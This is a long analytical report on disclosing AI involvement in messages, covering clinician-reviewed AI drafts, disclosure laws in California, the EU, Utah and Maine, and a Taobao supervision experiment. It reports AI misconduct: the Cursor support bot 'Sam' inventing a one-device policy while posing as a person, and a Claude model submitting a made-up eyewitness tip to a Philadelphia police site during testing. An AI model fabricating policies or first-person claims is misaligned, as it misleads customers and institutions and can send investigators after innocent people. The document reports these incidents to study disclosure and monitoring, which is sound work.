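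Some evidence suggests that clinicians read the drafts rather than approving everything at a glance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, an early study of 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health, found that they spent longer reading when drafts were available and no less time replying. In the Dutch hospital, extra reading time cancelled out the time saved on writing. However, the doctors in Biro's simulation had the drafts in front of them and still missed the errors.

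Clinics could measure how much clinicians' review reduces errors without planting mistakes in messages to real patients. They could save each AI draft alongside the reply the clinician sent, and have other clinicians judge both without knowing which was which. This would give the error rate before and after review. They could also ask patients how likely they thought the reply was to be correct, to check whether their trust is calibrated.

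### The price of admitting it

Clinicians have some reason to worry that patients will think less of them for using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines how disclosing AI use in one's own work affects others' trust. The tasks ranged from writing and analysis to art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently trusted someone less after such a disclosure, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

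Different wordings did not prevent the loss of trust, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. Trust also fell when people already knew about the AI use. Similarly, the food-ordering chatbot's reminders lowered trust even though they gave customers no new information.

Being found out is worse. In their own account for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that trust falls further when AI use comes to light later than when the person admits it. At first sight this makes honesty the safer choice, but it depends on how likely discovery is. If disclosure costs an amount of trust D, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is q, then concealment costs less on average whenever

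q·E < D

If patients lose twice as much trust when they discover undisclosed AI use as when the clinician discloses it, a clinician who cares only about keeping trust should conceal the AI's role as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. That chance is probably far lower, because patients can rarely tell whether an AI drafted a message.

Relying on voluntary disclosure can therefore penalise honesty. Suppose two doctors use the same AI drafts. One admits it and checks every reply against the patient's record, while the other keeps quiet and approves whatever the model writes. If patients respond as Schilke and Reimann's participants did, they may trust the less reliable doctor more. Compulsory disclosure would remove the advantage of hiding AI use only if everyone complied. In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust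 may fall on people who comply with disclosure rules and encourage others to hide their AI use.

The follow-up also examined why trust falls, and found that people who read that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, the person as less committed to the job, and the work as less authentic. A patient who infers the same about a doctor may be right, since the doctor may well have put in less effort. But a doctor who spends less effort on writing a message may still check it just as carefully, and only the checking affects whether the advice is correct.

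The loss may also be smaller in some settings. Participants in the Duke survey scored messages with an AI label only 0.13 points lower out of five, although the scores measured satisfaction with a message rather than trust in a person. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how much detail news articles should give about AI use and found that some kinds of disclosure did not lower readers' trust.

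### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a human. Messages that a clinician has reviewed are exempt, as are those about appointments, bills and other administrative matters. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of letters and emails, throughout online chats and video calls, and at both the start and the end of audio messages.

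These requirements do not apply if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". This exemption covers ordinary portal drafting, in which a clinician reads the draft and sends it. The original proposal did not include the exemption. The Medical Board of California (2024), which handles any violations by most doctors, listed it among recent amendments in August 2024, a month before the governor signed the bill.

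There are good arguments for exempting reviewed messages from the disclaimer. A professional is responsible for a reviewed message, which may not be true of a message straight from a chatbot. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep clinicians involved. If every message carried the same warning, patients might soon stop noticing it, and it would no longer show which messages a clinician had reviewed.

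The exemption applies once a draft has been reviewed, even if the review misses an error. AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to open the patient's record or to be the patient's own doctor. The doctors in Biro's simulation who read the draft about the sick child and sent it unchanged could have met the wording of the exemption. The parent would then have received dangerous advice without the disclaimer or the instructions for reaching a human that the law otherwise requires.

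Patients in California also can't learn much from a missing disclaimer. It may mean that a doctor wrote the message or that a doctor approved an AI's draft, and people who know about the law may take it as proof of careful checking. In the example with 5% faulty drafts, messages with a disclaimer would be right 95% of the time and messages without one 96.75% of the time, a much smaller difference than most patients would expect. Metnick, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, warns clinics against letting review become a rubber stamp and notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

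The exemption therefore makes sense as a rule about responsibility but fits poorly with the evidence on errors. A short notice on reviewed messages would tell patients more, and the Duke survey suggests that it would reduce satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five possible notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The researchers say that their health system is adopting it.

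That sentence is accurate if Dr. T. wrote the message and software tidied it up, but it reverses their roles if the software wrote the message and Dr. T. approved it. Nahar and colleagues' participants overlooked bad arguments under a similar label, "human with AI assistance". "An AI drafted this message and Dr. T. reviewed it" would be just as short and probably less popular, but it would give the patient with the swollen calf a better reason to call the clinic if the advice didn't seem to fit.

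## A support bot called Sam and the laws on disclosure

A patient whose doctor signs an AI's draft can at least hold the doctor responsible for it. In April 2025, a support agent called Sam told customers of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, about a new rule. Sam was a bot that had made up the rule. The EU and several American states now have laws on when companies must disclose that a bot is answering, but these laws don't require companies to tell customers how often the bot is wrong.

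### The email from Sam

Cursor logged some developers out when they switched between computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who asked customer support got an email from Sam calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Many programmers move between a desktop and a laptop all day, so the policy would have meant paying twice or giving up the tool.

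An AI system had written the email and made up the policy. Customers could actually use as many machines as they liked. Users discussed the email on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though it is unclear how many did. According to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, the company took about three hours to respond on Reddit, and by then the story had spread. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The company had recently changed its software to make logins more secure and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. Truell later wrote on Hacker News that Cursor now labelled AI replies to support emails.

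Users had fairly good reasons to believe Sam. The email came from the company's support address and explained something they had seen themselves. It also fitted what some of them already thought of Cursor. For example, one person who announced they were leaving complained that the company was taking away core features daily. Some of those who cancelled were reacting to another user's report of the email, so they would have seen an AI label only if that user had passed it on.

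Another customer described a similar mistake in *Cursor's Masterful AI Customer Service*, a post on the company's forum. An email about a failed card payment was so well worded that the customer felt certain a person had written it. The customer later paid an overdue bill, but the account stayed restricted for ten days and nobody answered the follow-up emails. Only the lack of replies convinced the customer that the company's emails were automated.

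### What a label would have prevented

Sam's email gave a false answer and did not disclose that a bot wrote it. Either problem could have occurred alone, since an employee could have misremembered the login rules and the bot could have explained them correctly under the name Sam. A label such as "AI support assistant" would have corrected users' belief about the source, but it would have helped with the false answer only if it had made them doubt the answer enough to check.

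How much doubt should a label have caused? Suppose a user thinks, before reading the email, that there is a 10% chance that Cursor has introduced a one-device rule. If the rule exists, both an employee and a bot would mention it. If it doesn't, an employee would invent it 1% of the time and a bot 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule exists is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92 if an employee wrote the email

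0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53 if a bot wrote it

A user who learns that Sam is a bot should go from near certainty that the rule is real to roughly even odds, and would be wise to ask again before cancelling. Confidence falls this far because the rule was surprising. If the user had already thought the rule 80% likely, learning that a bot wrote the email would lower confidence only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

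The calculation also assumes that the user knows bots invent policies more often than employees do, and the label doesn't provide that information. Cursor's customers worked with AI every day and had probably seen it make things up, so a label might have helped them more than it would help most people. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner identifying a chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect, though the users probably already knew it was an AI.

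Goldman quotes a post by Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who wrote that Cursor's leaders should have understood that AI makes mistakes, that it can't take responsibility for them, and that users hate it when a machine poses as a person. Labeling the bot as an AI addresses the last problem. To prevent the mistake, Cursor could have let the bot answer policy questions only from published rules and pass everything else to an employee.

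Laws other than those on disclosure determine whether a company is responsible for what its bot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot wrote. Unlike a duty to disclose, such rulings give companies a reason to make their bots more accurate.

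### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Providers are exempt if, in the circumstances, it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

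The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems by more than a year, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that it left the duty to disclose chatbots unchanged. The only transparency extension gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Companies that break the disclosure rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

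The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give its non-binding interpretation of the rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines say the duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust in the content and the interactions". The EU therefore justifies disclosure partly by an effect on trust that the experiments have had trouble finding.

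Under the guidelines, a bot called Sam can usually meet the disclosure requirement by stating plainly, before the first exchange, that it is an AI. An email from an AI agent could carry a label at the top. The bot's name alone is not enough, and both calling it an "assistant" and posting a general notice that a website's services use AI are too vague. Disclosure in the terms and conditions doesn't count unless people also see it in the conversation. The bot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. In higher-stakes cases, such as health advice, financial advice and complaints, the Commission thinks repeated reminders will probably be necessary.

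The Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases to situations that leave "almost no doubt" for an average member of the likely audience. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, and the guidelines say helpdesk chatbots need disclosure because users may take the replies for a person's. The experiments support this strictness, since even the clumsy bot Sara fooled about a quarter of the people who received no disclosure. AI systems that researchers build only to study whether people can recognise them are exempt, so experiments on hidden identity can continue.

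The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds its own bot is a provider. If the shop buys a finished bot, the software company has to build in the disclosure.

### Handoffs under the EU rule

When a service mixes AI and human replies, the guidelines require disclosure of the AI replies unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the customer's main contact. The duty remains even if an employee could step in. Lisa, the telecommunications company's bot, would therefore have to identify itself as an AI, which it did. The meal company's employees who sent AI suggestions under their own names would not have to mention the AI if they had properly reviewed what they sent.

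Article 50(1) does not require a company to announce that a person has taken over. Under this rule, Lisa's employer could still have employees answer under the bot's name without telling customers. When a bot takes over from an employee, that is its first interaction with the customer, so the notice would be due then. The position is less clear if the bot identified itself earlier in the chat and resumes after an employee has left. The guidelines require at least one notice at the start of a session, and for phone calls they also recommend reminders after interruptions or a change in the AI's role. But they also require a mixed service to disclose which specific replies are AI-generated, which suggests that one notice at the start may not be enough.

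The guidelines don't define "properly reviewed" for chats. For a different duty, which covers AI-written articles about matters of public interest, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, so checking the spelling doesn't count. If regulators applied the same standard to chats, an employee who clicked "send" after a glance would not have reviewed the message, and the customer should have been told about the AI. That would be stricter than California's exemption for AI-drafted medical messages. A customer or regulator would still find it hard to prove how carefully an employee had read a reply.

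### California, Utah and Maine

The United States has no general federal law like Article 50, and the states that have acted chose different tests.

California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019, is the oldest of these laws and the weakest for customer service. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law as passed would probably not have covered Sam, because Cursor wasn't trying to sell anything by explaining the logouts and seems not to have intended to deceive anyone about them. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so a company whose employees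 write some of the replies could argue that its service is not a bot. Ordinary phone calls fall outside the law because they are not online.

Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted at the start of high-risk interactions, for example when an AI uses someone's health information to give advice on an important decision. Businesses that disclose the AI clearly at the start and throughout the interaction are protected from penalties under these rules.

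A duty to answer truthfully would prevent false denials like the one a volunteer believed in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues. But customers who don't suspect a bot won't ask, and they need the information most.

Maine's 2025 law is the one that best fits what happened at Cursor. It bars a business from using an AI chatbot or similar technology with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies them that they are not. The law applies whether or not the business meant to deceive anyone. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam" and isn't labeled as AI would be hard to defend under this law.

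| Law | Who must disclose | When | Handoff during a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Provider of the AI system | By the first interaction, unless obvious | AI replies need disclosure, human ones don't |
| California, 2018 | Anyone using a bot to deceive people for a sale or vote | Before liability arises; clear disclosure is a defence | Not addressed |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses and licensed professionals using generative AI | When asked, or at the start of high-risk interactions | Not addressed, but customers can ask again |
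| Maine, 2025 | Businesses using chatbots with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | Not addressed directly |

None of these laws requires the notice to mention accuracy, so a bot that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can both comply by using the same notice. Other laws may still apply to a false answer. According to the EU's guidelines, EU consumer law prohibits misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product, which could include the number of devices a subscription covers.

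### Whether customers notice

A company can comply with a disclosure law and still leave customers unaware that they are talking to an AI. Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI* reports that 81% of brands say their AI agents identify themselves immediately, but only 22% of consumers say this happens. The survey is Twilio's own, and Twilio sells customer communication software, including a tool that checks whether a bot has disclosed that it is a bot. The article omits the number of people surveyed and the wording of the questions.

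The two percentages behind the 59-point gap measure different things, though Twilio treats the gap as a disagreement about a simple fact. Companies described their own bots, while consumers described their experience across many companies. If the companies that don't disclose handle more chats than the others, consumers will meet undisclosed bots more often than you would expect from the 81%. Consumers may also have forgotten some disclosures, and some companies may have exaggerated.

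Missed notices could explain the gap even if every company told the truth. In the experiment by van der Goot and colleagues, only 24% of people greeted by "Sara, a chatbot" later recognised that greeting. If 81% of companies disclose and 24% of customers notice, about 19% of customers would report a disclosure (0.81 × 0.24), close to Twilio's 22%. However, at least 95% of participants noticed the disclosures in the food-ordering experiments by De Cicco and colleagues. At that rate, about 77% of Twilio's consumers should have reported one. How many people notice evidently depends heavily on how and where the notice appears.

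Twilio suggests several reasons why customers miss notices. The disclosure may be in a small welcome message that they scroll past, or consist only of the word "agent" in the bot's name. It may appear in the website's chat but not in text messages, or a voice bot may say it quickly before the caller is ready to listen. Twilio recommends using the word "AI" in the first message and repeating the notice when the customer moves to another channel. A company can then check that customers received the disclosure by counting the transcripts that contain it, but it would have to ask them to find out whether they noticed it.

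The EU's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", when people stop seeing a notice because it appears everywhere. A label on each message might stay noticeable because it changes when the source changes, but nobody seems to have tested this in customer service.

Twilio also found that 75% of consumers believe they can identify an AI agent in text, but 90% failed when tested. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test. If passing required judging four conversations correctly, 94% of people who guessed would fail (1 − 0.5⁴). Still, the conclusion that people overestimate their ability fits the results of Yan and colleagues, whose participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones.

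### Reaching a person

Cursor labelled its AI support replies, but some customers who knew they were dealing with an AI still reported that they couldn't get an answer from a person. In 2026 one asked on the company's forum how to get a human reply, having received answers only from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant" even after requesting a person. Another wrote that the assistant had answered and closed three support requests in about ten days, including one that asked directly for a human. In the thread *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, someone advised customers to ask explicitly for human review and expect it might take a few replies. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, a customer reported that Sam had promised to connect them with a human, but they then heard nothing. These complaints come from people unhappy enough to post, so they don't show how often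 Cursor's support fails.

Access to a person matters for calibration because it makes the bot's answers easier to check. Suppose the customer with the laptop is 90% confident in the bot's answer and would lose $500 if it were wrong. Acting on it without checking costs $50 on average (0.1 × $500). A ten-minute call to an employee who knows the rules is probably worth it, but a week of emails is not. If the customer can't reach anyone, even well-calibrated doubt is of little use. An employee who looks up the answer in the same faulty database the bot used would not help either.

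Gartner (2026), a company that advises businesses on technology, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a human when a company uses generative AI for customer service. Half said that companies' use of it made their interactions easier, so many people who find it helpful also want to be able to reach a human. When Gartner asked those unwilling to use AI support what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, advises companies not to make AI a compulsory first step, and to let it attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. His advice fits the gatekeeper experiments of Kagan and colleagues, in which people avoided chatbots partly because they would have to join the back of another queue if the chatbot failed.

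Article 50 does not give anyone a right to a human, but other EU laws do in particular situations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a person can demand human intervention when a company makes an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan, entirely by automated means. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other internet intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. Since June 2026, people buying financial services at a distance have had a right to human intervention before they sign a contract if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. These three laws usually do not cover the returns chat of an ordinary online shop.

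Spain went further in December 2025, when it passed a law that entitles customers of large companies and basic services, such as energy and telecommunications, to ask for a person. The law gave companies a year to adapt. In the United States, senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025, which proposed requiring companies to disclose the use of AI at the start of a customer service call and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. California already requires AI-generated medical messages that no person has reviewed to include instructions for reaching a human.

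### Consent and reliability

The strongest reason to require disclosure may be that people decide what to reveal, how much time to spend and how to behave partly according to who they think is listening. A customer might spend ten minutes explaining that a bill is late because of a death in the family, hoping that the employee will make an exception. If the reader is a bot with no power to waive the fee, the customer has revealed something private for nothing. This wrongs the customer even if all the bot's answers were correct, because the customer had agreed to a conversation with a person.

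Some people object to being misled about who wrote a text, however good it is. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes someone who gets many emails from company founders and has never knowingly finished reading one that was signed by a human but written by an AI. The person's reason is that "It feels like being lied to". The European Commission lists personal autonomy and human dignity among the aims of the transparency rules. On this view, disclosure can serve its purpose even if it doesn't change how much users trust the text to be accurate.

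Companies may reply that customers who learn they are talking to a bot sometimes turn down a service that would have helped them, as some may have done in the sales calls studied by Luo and colleagues. People who defend disclosure on grounds of autonomy can accept this, since customers are entitled to refuse a bot for reasons that others find silly. The loss is harder to dismiss when customers refuse because of a false belief about what bots can do. Someone who hangs up because they think no bot can handle a contract has drawn a wrong conclusion from a true fact, so disclosure has not obviously made their choice more informed.

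The word "AI" is too broad to be a good guide to reliability. Suppose one shop's bot is right 95% of the time and another's 60%. A customer who knows only the average would be 77.5% confident in both, which is 17.5 percentage points too low for one and too high for the other. Disclosure can't correct either error, because both shops display the same notice. The average also changes as companies replace their bots, so what customers learned about AI support two years ago may no longer be true.

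Companies that use AI systems often have better information about them than their customers do. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes the description of transparency in the AI Act's preamble, which does not itself create a duty. The description includes making people, such as a customer in a support chat, aware that they are interacting with an AI. It also includes informing deployers (the organisations that use the system, such as the shop running the chat) of the system's "capabilities and limitations".

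A law could require companies to share some of this, for example by publishing how often their bot correctly answers questions about refunds or contracts. An overall figure would be easy to inflate, since thousands of simple questions about opening hours could hide frequent mistakes about refunds. Someone independent would have to choose the questions and check the answers. A simpler law would require a bot to link to the published rule whenever it states a policy. A customer who asked Sam for the one-device rule could then have discovered that no such page existed. A bot might invent a link, but the customer would find that out by clicking it.

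## AI agents working inside institutions

So far, the person reading an answer has usually been the one who asked for it. Besides answering questions, an AI agent may open support tickets, send emails and change records, and people who never dealt with the agent then act on the results. These colleagues and outsiders may assume that a person wrote what they are reading. A supervisor may not know either, because an agent's work can appear under an employee's name.

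Suppose an agent in the shop's support department chats with the customer about the laptop and notes in the customer's record that there is a receipt. Two weeks later, a warehouse employee who never saw the chat accepts the parcel based only on that one-line note.

When an AI agent copies a note into several records, the note can look better supported than it is. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a receipt exists, and support notes are right 90% of the time. One note that mentions a receipt raises the odds to 9 to 1. If the ticket, the customer's record and an email to the warehouse all mention it, an employee who takes them for three separate checks will put the odds at 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if the agent checked once and copied the result twice, the odds are still 9 to 1.

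The people in Yan's group chats could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, and employees would probably do no better with a one-line note. This is an inference, because those people were strangers chatting online. Colleagues know how their coworkers write and can ask them questions, but workplace records are often short and formulaic, which leaves few clues. Employees may also need to see outcomes to learn how far to trust such notes, as the participants advised by an unidentified source did, though this too is an inference. That feedback may not reach them. For example, warehouse staff may discover that a receipt is missing without anyone in support hearing of it.

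### Supervising an agent at Taobao

The best evidence from a working institution comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of the month, the workers personally handled every chat that reached them. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent in some of their chats, while the other 345 carried on as before.

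The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. It used a language model to work out the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the company's standard procedures. One monitoring program looked for signs of customer frustration, and another looked for requests the agent could no longer handle. If either raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also step in whenever they expected a problem, but they were handling other customers at the same time.

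In describing the design, the researchers don't mention what customers were told about who was answering. In an example transcript, a customer who had paid 653 and got back only 598 asks where the rest is. The AI agent replies that there is no problem with the refund. A human worker then takes over, finds a service fee missing from the refund and returns the money. No message announces the change, and both call the customer "Dear". Wang and colleagues mention that failed attempts by the agent could make customers doubt who or what was serving them, but their data came from logs, transcripts and ratings, so we don't know how many customers had such doubts.

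The agent made the chats it was eligible for about 15% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points out of 5. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this rise was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. Workers with an agent got ratings 0.09 points higher in the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they switched away from those customers less often.

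Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and ratings did not change significantly. A manager who looked only at these averages would have missed the drop in ratings, which was visible only because Alibaba had recorded which chats were suitable for the agent and which workers had one.

### When the workers stepped in

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, among other things. The changes in length below are converted from the logarithms they analysed:

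| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers returning within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm about a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Alarm about frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alarm | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

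When the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, workers rescued the chat, though it took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers. After taking over those chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm, and a language model classed 44% of them as proactive, compared with 58%. Workers showed about as much empathy in both cases. The researchers suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they could no longer satisfy. Alarms about frustration also tended to come late in the chat, and the researchers recommend stepping in earlier.

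But the comparison makes these rescues look worse than they were, because the frustrated group contains only chats that had already gone wrong, while the matched group includes many customers who stayed calm throughout. Customers who lose patience with a human would presumably give low ratings too. The workers may also have sent fewer messages because they arrived later and had less left to discuss. Nobody randomised when workers stepped in, so it is plausible but unproven that earlier help would have rescued more of these chats.

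Chats in which nobody stepped in were rated 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a worker, even though the same kind of selection should have favoured them, since they had triggered no alarm. They made up 35% of chats and account for about two thirds of the agent's total loss in ratings (0.35 × 0.86 ≈ 0.30, out of about 0.45). Most of the dissatisfaction was therefore in chats that neither the monitoring programs nor the workers had picked out.

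Customers in these chats did not return more often, so the agent may have solved their problems about as well as a worker would have. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to its communication style. If they are right, the ratings are a poor guide to its reliability. But a customer who accepts a wrong answer may not return within a week either, and only about one chat in six received a rating. Someone would have to check the agent's answers to find out whether customers trusted it too little.

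Workers may have had little reason to do that checking, because they earned the same fee for these standardised chats whether they or the agent resolved them. The researchers mention a quality bonus only for the other chats. The agent dates from 2024, and one built on a current model would probably need human help less often.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Alibaba ran the agent at Taobao and kept the logs. An institution that receives a message from someone else's agent has no such logs and may not know that an agent was involved. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com with an invented tip. The Philadelphia police use the site to collect information on unsolved killings.

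Anthropic had been testing a Claude model by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In its tip, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It placed the sighting near a street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

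Nothing in the text showed that software had written it. An investigator who compared it with the page might have noticed that there was no description to match, but a confused human witness could make the same mistake. The spelling and tone would not have helped much, since many real tips are probably just as short and vague.

The accuracy of the tip depends on who wrote it, unlike that of an answer about a returns policy. A bot can give the correct number of days as well as an employee can, but "I recall seeing someone" is a claim about the writer's own experience. A model that has only read a web page has not seen anyone on that street, so an investigator who knew the source could have dismissed the tip without further checks. The tip resembles the AI-written sympathy in the empathy experiments in this respect, but believing it could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

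Claude's false tip went to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This spared them a false lead, but nobody had realised that the tip was false or that an AI had sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in the website's records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip. The police, who heard about it 81 days after it arrived, called the delay "unacceptable".

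The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs all along, but records of an agent's actions are of little use until somebody examines them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The company has notified the government agencies involved and, according to Bot Mutiny, switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring works. We can't tell from this incident how often agents send false information to institutions, because other cases may have gone undetected.

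### How many agents identify themselves

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and tools for automating business tasks. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

The researchers summarise this by saying that most agents do not tell users or third parties that they are AI, but that claim goes further than their evidence. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even though this is undocumented. The developers of only four agents sent substantive comments on the draft entries. A count of products also does not show how much of the text people receive comes from agents that do not disclose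 that they are AI.

Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to the buyer. The shop with the laptop customer would have to add the notice itself, and might think to inform the customer but not the warehouse staff. The EU's disclosure rule, which took effect after the index was compiled, may not fill this gap. It covers people who interact directly with an AI system, and an employee who reads an agent's note two weeks later is arguably not doing that.

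Agents that browse the web also leave technical traces. A browser sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software in use. Seven of the 30 agents have published stable strings and internet addresses, so websites can recognise them. Another six use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like people browsing. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant". The comparison is fair for reading a public page, but a human assistant who filled in a police form claiming to be an eyewitness would be lying, no matter who sent them.

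### Signatures and records of authorship

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index to prove its identity cryptographically. It signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI, the developer, has published. A match shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent and not from an imitator. If the agent in Philadelphia had signed its requests, and the website had checked the signature and stored the result with the tip, anyone who opened the tip could have seen that software sent it.

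Inside an institution, the harder problem is keeping track of who did what to a piece of text. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording this. The proposal, by employees of the company Brightbeam AI, is a working draft with two software versions that people can try. CHAP registers every participant in a shared workspace as, for example, a human, an agent or a service. It records their assignments, drafts, edits and approvals in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite.

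In one of their examples, an agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund above its limit. A reviewer changes the wording and the amount and records goodwill as the reason. A second reviewer must approve the new amount before another agent pays the customer. The log keeps the exact changes and a short code computed from the text. If anyone alters the text later, the code will no longer match. Reviewers can also sign their approvals so they can't later deny them. An auditor can then follow the case from start to finish, and the warehouse employee could see that an agent had noted the receipt and no person had checked it.

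A signed approval proves only that somebody approved the text. The doctors who missed dangerous errors in AI-drafted replies could still have signed those replies.

### Privacy, cost and forged labels

A log of every edit is also a detailed record of how each employee works. Managers could use it to rank people by how often they overrule the agent, and employees who know this may approve drafts they would otherwise have changed. The log may also hold customers' private messages, and if nobody can alter it, the institution may have trouble deleting personal data when a customer is entitled to that. It can reduce this problem by keeping the messages outside the log, where it can delete them, and storing only the codes computed from them in the log.

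Identifiers for agents raise a different privacy problem. A signature that names only the product reveals little about its user, but one that is unique to each user's agent would let websites track that person across the internet. Making people prove that they are human would be worse still. A witness to a murder may send a tip only if it is anonymous, so police who required this proof to keep out invented tips would also lose real ones.

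Automatic logging takes little of anyone's time, but explaining decisions takes longer. The average chat at Taobao lasted 462 seconds, so the agent's overall gain of about 3% amounted to roughly 15 seconds a chat. If workers had spent 15 seconds writing down a reason in every chat, the gain would have disappeared. Asking for reasons only when someone overrules an agent or a case involves a lot of money would take less time.

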